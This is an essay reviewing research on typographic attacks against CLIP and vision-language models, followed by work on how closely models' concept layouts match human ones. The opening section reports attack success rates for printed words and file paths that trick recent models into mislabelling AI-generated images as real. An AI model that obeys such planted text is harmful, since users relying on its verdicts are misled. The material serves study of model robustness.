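Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, printed misleading text across the top of images and asked more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, whether each image was a real photograph or AI-generated. A generative model may also follow an instruction written in an image, such as "Answer: REAL", without being wrong about what the image shows.

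The next table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong on the larger of the study's two image collections. The file path was a line of text with a folder named "real" or "fake".

| Added text | GPT-5.4, real images | GPT-5.4, AI images | Claude Sonnet 5, real images | Claude Sonnet 5, AI images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| "FAKE" or "REAL" | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
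| A file path | 79.5% | 17.4% | 97.4% | 13.8% |

The random words changed few answers, so the meaning of the text caused most of the errors. But judging whether an image is real is much harder than recognising an apple. Without any added text, GPT-5.4 identified only 48.7 percent of the AI images in this collection, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 41.8 percent. A folder name is also reasonable evidence of where a file came from, whereas a note on an apple is no evidence that it is an iPod. These results show that text can change recent models' answers when the picture provides little evidence, but they don't measure how often the same models would misname an ordinary object.

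In 42 of 48 comparisons, misleading text succeeded more often when a model reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. The word "FAKE" changed 42.4 percent of Qwen3.8's correct answers about real images when the model answered directly, and 87.1 percent when it reasoned first. In some of its written reasoning, the model cited the added text as evidence for its verdict. Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable. In a test on 100 real images, the same word changed 56.7 percent of the correct answers from a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and 88.8 percent of those from one with 27 billion. A larger language model thus seems to help when the object is easy to see, but it can make misleading text more influential when the image is ambiguous.

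## How far does the models' layout of concepts match the human one?

Most photographs carry no misleading label, and on these a model could resemble people by treating the same things as alike. Concept geometry describes which things a system places near each other and along which dimensions they differ. If people judge a wolf to be more like a dog than like a truck, and the model's embedding of a wolf is closer to that of a dog than to that of a truck, the two layouts agree on that point, though perhaps for different reasons. A network could place tomatoes near cherries because both are red and round, while a person could do so because both are food.

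### Why the layouts might converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. Images and text are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying world. Huh and colleagues expect larger and more general networks to converge because few representations work well for many tasks and because training favours simple solutions.

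They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has one picture and one description, and neither leaves anything out. In that world, a contrastive network trained on things that occur close together would learn to score the similarity of two things by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. CLIP's ideal score for an image and a text has the same form. The probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a network trained on either would arrive at the same layout. But the formula depends only on what occurs together. A written name often appears beside the thing it names, so a network could fit the formula perfectly and still place the name close to the thing.

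AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, discuss a related idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, its best-known proponent, notes that one can predict a gas's effect on its surroundings from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking each molecule. He thinks most of the world can be summarized this way, that everyday human concepts largely correspond to these summaries, and that many kinds of mind would learn them. If so, people might be able to find a human concept inside an AI system and direct the system's goals at it.

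One objection is that the most useful summary depends on a system's senses and tasks, and that concepts such as fairness may have no counterpart in physics. Another is that a system can learn a concept without relying on it. CLIP's embedding of a mislabelled apple often contains enough information to identify the apple, but CLIP still classifies it by the word on the label.

### How strong is the evidence for convergence?

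Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten were shared. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

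Some other measures of agreement rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by shuffling the image-caption pairs to measure how much agreement arose by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence of the overall layouts largely disappeared, but agreement on which items were neighbours remained.

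Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even shared neighbours are a coarse measure. In a collection of 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. When they searched 15 million images and captions, the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between vision and language models held steady only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but much less on which members of a category are most alike.

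Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement stopped rising with the ability of recent language models. This result seems to depend on the captions. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), which tested 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with detailed captions and 0.46 with Wikipedia captions. But that study also used 1,024 pairs at a time, so it does not answer the objection about coarseness.

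*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to convergence, reporting that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments, even when an image can have several captions and a caption several images. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cautions that some of such agreement may come from spurious correlations. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

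### Comparisons with brain activity

Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues compared CLIP with the human hippocampus, where researchers have found concept cells. They analyzed brain scans of five people who had each seen 50 test pictures 35 times. They used representational similarity analysis, the method Lemesle and colleagues applied to CLIP, to check whether pictures that produced similar activity in the brain also did so in the network.

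The researchers estimated the best result any model could achieve by measuring how well the participants' results agreed with one another. For the whole hippocampus, this noise ceiling was −0.012, indistinguishable from zero, so they kept only the 30 voxels (small blocks of tissue) that responded most strongly. These gave a more reliable signal.

As a group, networks trained on several kinds of input, such as images and text, fitted hippocampal activity better than networks trained on images or text alone, and they reached the noise ceiling. However, CLIP on its own was not significantly better than an ordinary ResNet, and the ceiling is based on data from five people and 30 selected voxels. Because the participants saw only pictures, the experiment could not test whether the hippocampus relates pictures to written words as CLIP does.

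Evidence from language is broader but still shows only partial agreement. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used scans of 113 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They also compared three language models, each trained on one of these languages, by rotating one model's embeddings to fit another's on half of the sentences. On the other half, the rotated embeddings had an average correlation of 0.115 with the other model's. A program trained to predict English listeners' brain activity from the English model also predicted activity in the French and Chinese listeners.

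### Which object is the odd one out?

Similarity judgments allow a more direct comparison with people. A participant sees photographs of three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. Whether people pair two objects depends on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but not if it is wine. The main collection of these judgments, THINGS, has 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). To get a choice from an encoder, researchers find the two most similar embeddings and count the third object as the odd one out.

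People often disagree when choosing from a set of three objects, so no model can predict every choice. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates the ceiling for predicting individual choices at 67.67 percent. The most common choice for each set is more stable, with a ceiling of 86.3 percent. Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) used that standard to test 45 models on 500 sets.

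| Model | Agreement with the most common human choice |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.6% |
| DINOv2 | 43.2% |
| SigLIP | 45.6% |
| CLIP | 49.8% |
| Human ceiling | 86.3% |

CLIP did best of the 15 encoders, but it scored less than a third of the way from chance to the ceiling. Ten of 23 closed models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families did better than CLIP. None of the seven open generative models beat the 39 percent a model could get by always choosing the same position. The generative models received all three objects in one numbered picture, while the encoders received them separately, so some of the open models may have failed because of the format.

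Models that recognize objects better do not necessarily lay out concepts in a more humanlike way. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found a correlation of only 0.099 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with human odd-one-out choices. The training objective affected this agreement, but the architecture did not appear to.

Athreya and Malladi found a similar separation when models had to recognise objects from black silhouettes. They measured whether a model made errors on the same pictures as people, after allowing for its overall accuracy. CLIP was about as accurate as people, and its errors matched theirs almost as much as two people's errors match each other. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its errors matched theirs much less.

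### The dimensions behind the choices

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues investigated the properties behind odd-one-out choices. They used the human choices from THINGS and 20 million choices from VGG-16, an image classifier. For people and the network separately, they described each object with a short list of numbers that best predicted the choices. The lists had 68 numbers, or dimensions, for people and 70 for VGG-16.

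The network's overall layout had a correlation of 0.55 with the human one. Most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is or is used for, such as food, whereas more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as roundness, or mixed the two. CLIP also relied more on appearance than people did, but by a smaller margin.

Even dimensions that seemed to match human ones could differ from them. VGG-16's "animal" dimension was low for some pictures of animals and high for some cages and pieces of mesh. People and the network also often made the same choice based on different dimensions, so the rate of agreement can overstate how similar their concepts are.

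In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from language models, some of which also accept images. From these they derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that corresponded to activity in brain regions selective for faces, bodies and places. They concluded that the models' concepts are similar to human ones but not identical. The models that accept images matched human choices better, according to Xinhua (2025), China's state news agency. The match with brain activity is stronger evidence of humanlike concepts than the fact that people could interpret the dimensions, because VGG-16's dimensions also looked humanlike until Mahner and colleagues compared them with people's.

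Text alone seems to leave out part of the human layout. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. They found that text-only models did not recover the features that depend on the senses and movement.

### The modality gap

In CLIP, images and texts occupy separate regions of what is supposed to be a shared space. A photograph of an apple can therefore be closer to a photograph of a truck than to its own caption. Liang and colleagues first described this modality gap in 2022, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). A common measure is the distance between the centres of the two regions:

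gap = ‖x̄ − t̄‖

Here x̄ is the average image embedding and t̄ is the average text embedding.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the random weights with which training begins. An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and CLIP's two encoders start with different cones. The contrastive loss then does little to bring the cones together, partly because it uses a softmax. Adding the same amount to every similarity multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same.

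A second explanation is that the loss itself is the main cause. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which moving the two regions closer together increased the loss. It also cites evidence that neither initialisation nor differences between the data cause the gap. *UOT-Gap* (2026) credits Yaras and colleagues with finding that mismatched pairs and the softmax factor preserve the gap.

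The third explanation is that captions contain less information than images. For example, the caption "a dog" omits the breed, the lawn and the weather. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) tests this idea mathematically with two images that share one caption. The loss pulls all three embeddings to the same point, leaving no gap. Missing information therefore does not have to create a gap, but such a small example cannot rule out that it contributes to the gap in CLIP.

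Whatever its cause, a constant offset need not disturb the relations between concepts. Suppose that every image embedding is x = u + m, where u represents the picture's content and m is the same for all images. If we ignore the rescaling of embeddings, the difference between the scores of two labels, a and b, is

x · a − x · b = u · (a − b) + m · (a − b)

An offset shared by all the texts cancels in a − b, the difference between the labels. The last term is the same for every picture, and it is zero if m is at right angles to a − b. The gap may therefore have little effect on zero-shot classification. It matters more when a search ranks images and texts together, because texts then have an advantage over images when the query is text.

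The evidence fits this account fairly well. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites experiments in which closing the gap helped models match images with texts, but zero-shot classification accuracy was not strongly related to the gap. Closing it after training can also make a model worse. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's effects and remedies vary by task.

So the gap alone is poor evidence against a shared concept space, but images and texts also differ in ways that a constant offset cannot explain. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) tested 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", with words and with averaged pictures of the same concepts. A constant offset cancels here too, because the test subtracts one embedding and adds another. Every text encoder, including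 CLIP's, placed the right answer among the ten closest of 746 concepts more than 75 percent of the time, but every image encoder did so less than 45 percent.

Gideoni and colleagues infer that no linear map can convert one layout into the other. Their proof applies to exact analogies, but analogies in real models are only approximate. Countries and cities are also hard to represent with a few photographs, so some of the difference comes from the pictures chosen. The gap doesn't affect the neighbour test used by Huh and colleagues, because that test compares images only with images and captions only with captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that some separately trained vision and language models matched each other more closely on this test than CLIP's two encoders did.

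### Agreement on ordinary images

None of these results predicts what a model will do when a word and an object conflict. In the earlier approximation, o + s·w, the strength s of the writing is zero when a picture has no text, so w has no effect. Two systems could therefore agree on every picture without text and still respond very differently to a written label.

Take an apple, a pear and an iPod, with invented similarities of 0.8 between the apple and the pear and 0.3 between the apple and the iPod. A person and a network with these values would both choose the iPod as the odd one out. Now put the label "iPod" on the apple, and suppose that in the network the writing has a similarity of 0.9 to the iPod and 0.2 to the pear. The network pairs the apple with the iPod once

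0.3 + 0.9s > 0.8 + 0.2s

or when s is greater than about 0.71. A person would presumably still choose the iPod. Adding misleading labels to some THINGS photographs would test this directly.

Existing results from the two kinds of test conflict. ViT-B-32, the CLIP model that came closest to people among Athreya and Malladi's encoders, agreed with people more than a SigLIP model of similar size did about which object was the odd one out. But Westerhoff and colleagues' handwritten notes misled ViT-B-32 much more easily than the SigLIP model.

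CLIP can also differ from people on unusual images that contain no writing. In *TRACE* (2026), the same small CLIP model had to match people's descriptions to 12 tangrams, which are black figures made from the same seven pieces. It chose the right one 17.76 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for people and 8.3 percent for random guessing.

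## Is the fusion humanlike abstraction or a foreign structure?

CLIP partly agrees with people about which things are alike when photographs contain no writing. They disagree more when a photograph contains a misleading label, because CLIP gives answers that no literate adult would give. Researchers and commentators have suggested four explanations: the fault may lie in CLIP's concept, in something looser than a concept, in the question CLIP is asked, or in how CLIP combines what it reads with what it sees.

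### Four explanations

OpenAI explained the error as a side effect of abstraction, since a network that responds the same way to a photograph and a cartoon of a spider may also respond the same way to a spider and its written name. It noted that CLIP outperformed earlier systems on test sets that include sketches, cartoons and statues, but warned that CLIP may "over-abstract common patterns", meaning that it may oversimplify and then overgeneralise.

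A weaker explanation is that each neuron responds to a set of loosely associated things. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the neurons to topic features, and some of its examples fit that description much better than they fit a concept. One neuron for "morning" also fires for pictures of breakfast, and a Hitler neuron responds to German food. Breakfast is only associated with morning, unlike a drawing of a spider, which is one form in which a spider can appear. OpenAI's announcement came close to this view when it described CLIP's highest layers as organising images into "a loose semantic collection of ideas".

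According to the captioning explanation, CLIP correctly picks the text that goes with a picture, and people mistake that text for the name of an object. Several people made this argument online within days of the announcement. Lemesle and colleagues also considered it, noting that "a photo of X" could refer to a written word as well as to a thing.

The remaining explanation is that CLIP mixes two signals. It reads text and recognises objects by partly separate routes, but it adds the results into one embedding and cannot choose between them afterwards. Lemesle and colleagues described part of this idea when they suggested that an image encoder could represent the written word "dog" differently from a picture of a dog and still respond more strongly to the word. Experiments by Materzyńska and colleagues and by Hufe and colleagues support the idea that the routes are partly separate.

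### The reaction on the Alignment Forum

Soon after the article appeared, a user posted a link to it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. The user found the neurons unsurprising after GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier systems for generating text and images. But the user still felt that the neurons came uncomfortably close to a network that understands abstract concepts, and so to artificial general intelligence.

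A newsletter writer on the forum objected to calling the attack an elementary mistake. The writer thought CLIP might well "know" that the picture showed an apple with a piece of paper on it, and might answer "iPod" only because it had to complete a caption with a single category. Another user replied that better captions had already solved the problem, and the writer accepted this as demonstrating that CLIP did know.

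There was little evidence for that solution. The person who devised the captions had tried them on a small set of pictures, and soon reported that they failed on some of OpenAI's examples. In Lemesle and colleagues' much larger test, the printed word still changed about a third of CLIP's answers at the narrower category level, even when the captions named it.

Saying that CLIP "knows" the apple is there can also mean either that its embedding contains information about the apple or that CLIP can use that information when the picture also contains a word. The first can be true even if the second is false.

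### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions that follow from each explanation in its strongest form. Their proponents did not spell out most of them.

| Test | Abstraction | Loose association | Captioning | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up words | Little effect, because they name nothing | Little effect, because they have no topic | CLIP picks captions that repeat them, but not a wrong object | CLIP matches them by their letters, and they can disturb other answers |
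| Related words | Other names for a thing work like its usual name | Any word on the same topic can work | A word works if it makes the caption more likely | Relatedness matters only if the reading route carries meaning |
| Removing reading heads | Recognition of objects suffers too | No clear prediction | Object naming improves and caption matching gets worse | Object naming improves at little cost |
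| Clearer prompts | Little help | They help only by changing which topics the labels mention | The error mostly disappears | Partial help |
| Larger language model, same encoder | Little help | Little help | It helps by understanding the question better | It helps if it can use the word and the object separately |

#### Made-up and related words

Tests with made-up words suggest that neither abstraction nor loose association fully explains typographic attacks. When "zarp" was printed on an image and offered as a label, CLIP always chose it, although the word has no meaning or topic. Goh and colleagues wrote that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, but matching printed letters to a label doesn't require a neuron that responds to both a word and a thing.

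They had themselves found neurons that respond to spelling, and suspected that these help CLIP represent text it can't fully read, much as a child spells out an unfamiliar word. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* gives a similar example from a transformer, where one feature groups pictures containing "Tamron" with pictures containing "Tabor". Tamron makes camera lenses, so the link is more likely to be spelling than meaning.

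The captioning explanation easily accounts for "zarp", but mixing better explains why random text produced wrong object categories in Materzyńska and colleagues' test. However, their result combines real words with nonsense strings, so it doesn't show how much harm the nonsense did by itself.

Related words and symbols give the best evidence for association, since "meow" produced "Siamese cat" and dollar signs produced "piggy bank". Abstraction explains these cases only if it includes anything people associate with a subject, which makes it hardly different from association. For mixing to explain them, the reading route must carry some of a word's meaning as well as its spelling.

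Testing whether related words mislead a model more than unrelated ones is less informative, because relatedness has opposing effects that can cancel out. Lemesle and colleagues found no difference in CLIP, and other researchers found one in Qwen3-VL, but neither result rules out any of the explanations.

#### Reading heads

Removing reading heads gives the strongest support for mixing. In one of Hufe and colleagues' examples, a firearm had the wrong word on it, and CLIP gave "banana" 96.8 percent and "firearm" 3.2 percent. After they reduced the reading heads' influence, "firearm" rose to 75.4 percent. CLIP still recognized objects in ordinary pictures almost as well as before.

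This result rules out a network that represents words and objects identically at every stage. The two could still share a representation near the end, because removing the heads could block the word's route to it and leave the object's route intact. The separation between routes is also incomplete. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* selects only the heads at the extreme end of its scale and leaves the intermediate ones unclassified.

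#### Prompts and language models

Clearer prompts help CLIP less than the captioning explanation predicts. Ambiguity in the caption also cannot explain LLaVA's errors, because LLaVA was asked explicitly about the picture.

Westerhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA did much better with a larger language model from another family, even though the image encoder was the same. This is hard to explain if the encoder had irreversibly fused the word and the object. The result fits both mixing and captioning, since the larger model may be better at separating the two kinds of information, at understanding the question, or at both. However, a larger model did not help with detecting AI-generated images.

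### Which explanations are compatible?

The captioning explanation concerns why CLIP learned to use writing, and the mixing explanation concerns how writing affects its answer, so both can be true. The association explanation can also be true, because it describes some of the content that the two routes share. Abstraction remains plausible too for photographs, drawings and statues, where CLIP recognises a thing despite large differences in appearance.

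Only the strongest versions of these claims conflict. CLIP cannot have a single representation for a word and its object at every stage if it also has partly separate routes for them. And if models make similar errors when asked about the object, not every error can be a correct answer about captions.

The earlier formula for the image embedding can express the combination that best fits the results. Divide the part that comes from writing into meaning, m, and letters, l:

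x = o + s(m + l)

Here o is the part from the object and s is the strength of the writing. If a is the true label and p the false one, the false label wins when

s[m · (p − a) + l · (p − a)] > o · (a − p)

The two terms in the brackets are the pushes from the writing's meaning and from its letters. The right-hand side is the true label's lead when the image has no writing. Suppose this lead is 0.02 in each of the following invented cases.

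| Writing on the apple | False label | Push from meaning | Push from letters | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod | iPod | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| music player | iPod | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 |
| zarp | zarp | 0 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The "meow" attack on a linear probe resembles the second row, where only meaning contributes. In an ordinary attack with an exact category name, both factors contribute.

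Researchers could estimate how much meaning and spelling each contribute by printing "sofa", "couch" and "soda" on the same photographs and offering "sofa" as the false label. If "couch" misled CLIP nearly as often as "sofa" did, meaning would account for most of the effect, whereas a similar result for "soda" would point to spelling. Existing measurements suggest that spelling often has the larger influence on how CLIP represents written words, but they do not show its share of the errors.

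### The word and the thing

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The sentence "Paris is on the Seine" uses the word to refer to a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. The person who proposed the better captions in 2021 thought CLIP's error came partly from this distinction. A caption that mentions "iPod" would suit an apple with an iPod label, but people interpret CLIP's answer as using the word to name the object.

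People don't always explicitly grasp the distinction between a name and the thing it names. In *Thought and Language*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described young children who thought a cow could not be called "ink", because ink is for writing and a cow gives milk. In a game that renamed a dog "cow", a child concluded that the dog must have little horns. This resembles CLIP's mistake, because changing the name changed what the child believed about the animal. Yet the child plainly had some concept of a dog and could recognise one.

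A reasonable requirement for having a concept is therefore the practical ability to treat a word and its object differently. Requiring an explicit theory of names is too strict, since a child who can't explain what a name is will still try to eat an apple and not the word "apple".

#### What does the neuron stand for?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor discussed a related difficulty, which he called the disjunction problem. Suppose a mental symbol activates for horses and for cows on dark nights. It might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. The Spider-Man neuron raises the same problem. Its response to the written word "spider" is a mistake only if the neuron stands for spiders themselves rather than for anything related to spiders.

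Fodor proposed that a mistaken response depends on the correct one. For example, cows activate the horse symbol only because horses do, but horses would still activate it if cows did not. CLIP's response to printed words does not clearly meet this condition. CLIP could learn to match the printed word "spider" to captions containing "spider" without seeing any photographs of spiders, much as it can match nonsense strings. Its response to the word may therefore be partly independent of its response to the animal, which on Fodor's account would favour the topic interpretation.

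#### Combining concepts

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that thinkers must be able to recombine their concepts, a condition he called the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is happy must also be able to think that Anna is happy. In the apple example, a system that meets this condition must distinguish "an apple labelled 'iPod'" from "an iPod labelled 'apple'".

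Cheng and colleagues' captions did not include such a reversed pair. If CLIP could reliably choose between the two captions in such a pair, it would have at least a basic form of the distinction between a word and the thing it names.

A concept can cover different forms of a thing even if the links between those forms have to be learned. Schwettmann and colleagues discuss Molyneux's problem, the question of whether someone born blind who gained sight would immediately recognise by sight objects they already knew by touch. In a study of people who had sight-restoring surgery, they could not do this at first but learned to within days. So the fact that CLIP has to learn which words go with which pictures is not evidence that its concepts are nonhuman.

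How people can use the link may matter more. Quian Quiroga, who discovered the Halle Berry cell, told *New Scientist* that "it's not enough to see something familiar and match it", and emphasised how the brain connects what a person sees with memory. Goh and colleagues left this part of his remark out of their main text because they considered it less relevant to CLIP. But this connection with memory is a large difference between people and CLIP, whose task is to match images with text.

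### Does the fault lie in selection?

Irrelevant words also affect people's answers, as in the Stroop effect, but nobody concludes from this that people lack concepts of colours. In people, the conflict seems to arise when they select an answer, after they have recognised the picture. If CLIP also represents the apple correctly and fails only when selecting an answer, its concept of an apple could be sound.

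Some evidence supports this defence. Linear probes could still identify the object from the class token, and changing the labels recovered some of the lost accuracy.

However, researchers had to train the probes and the altered labels to extract this information. A tree's rings contain information about its age, but the tree has no concept of age. Similarly, CLIP may have no concept of apples if it cannot use the information that a probe extracts. This depends on the theory of concepts. If a concept of apples is an internal state that carries information about them, CLIP may have one. If having the concept also requires applying it appropriately in judgements, CLIP's concept is at best incomplete.

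CLIP's text encoder never receives the picture, so it cannot ignore the writing in it. Treating the text encoder as CLIP's counterpart to human selection, as Lemesle and colleagues do, therefore overstates what CLIP can do.

The defence works better for generative models. Retraining only the language model in Qwen2.5-VL almost eliminated its errors, so the fault lay largely in how the language model used the visual information it received. Even if the language model only learned to reject any printed option, that would still be a change in how it selects an answer.

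### Can models learn human concepts from human data?

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to hope that models trained on human data will acquire human concepts. The implications of the typographic attack for this hope depend on why the attack works. For example, a company might want a vision system to check photographs of buildings for fire extinguishers.

If abstraction is the cause, the system has roughly the right concept but applies it too widely, to signs as well as extinguishers. Training it on signs without extinguishers might correct this. Lemesle and colleagues suggest that developers could try to make such biases more humanlike instead of removing them, by controlling what a model learns from language and vision and when. In people, interference from words is closely linked to how words help them recognise pictures.

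It would be more discouraging if the system relied on loose association, responding to smoke alarms, firefighters and safety posters because they often appear in similar contexts. It would then have learned human associations from human data without the limits that people place on the concept. Older systems for answering questions about pictures had a comparable problem even without misleading writing. Lemesle and colleagues describe how a model asked the color of a green banana might answer yellow, because bananas usually are.

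Under the captioning explanation, the result depends on the training task. People rarely write captions to name every visible object, so a model can accurately learn what people write about buildings without learning to report what the buildings contain. Training on more captions of the same kind would not necessarily help, but training on direct questions about objects might.

If the system mixes its representations of objects and writing, it could have a usable representation of an extinguisher that a sign sometimes outweighs. Researchers could then keep that representation and change how the system combines it with writing, as they did by removing attention heads that read text or retraining a language model. Besides finding a humanlike concept in the network, they would have to know what else could determine the network's answer.

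Tests on ordinary photographs could miss the problem in all four cases, because signs usually hang near the extinguishers. The company would need to include photographs of extinguishers without signs, signs without extinguishers, and extinguishers with the wrong label.
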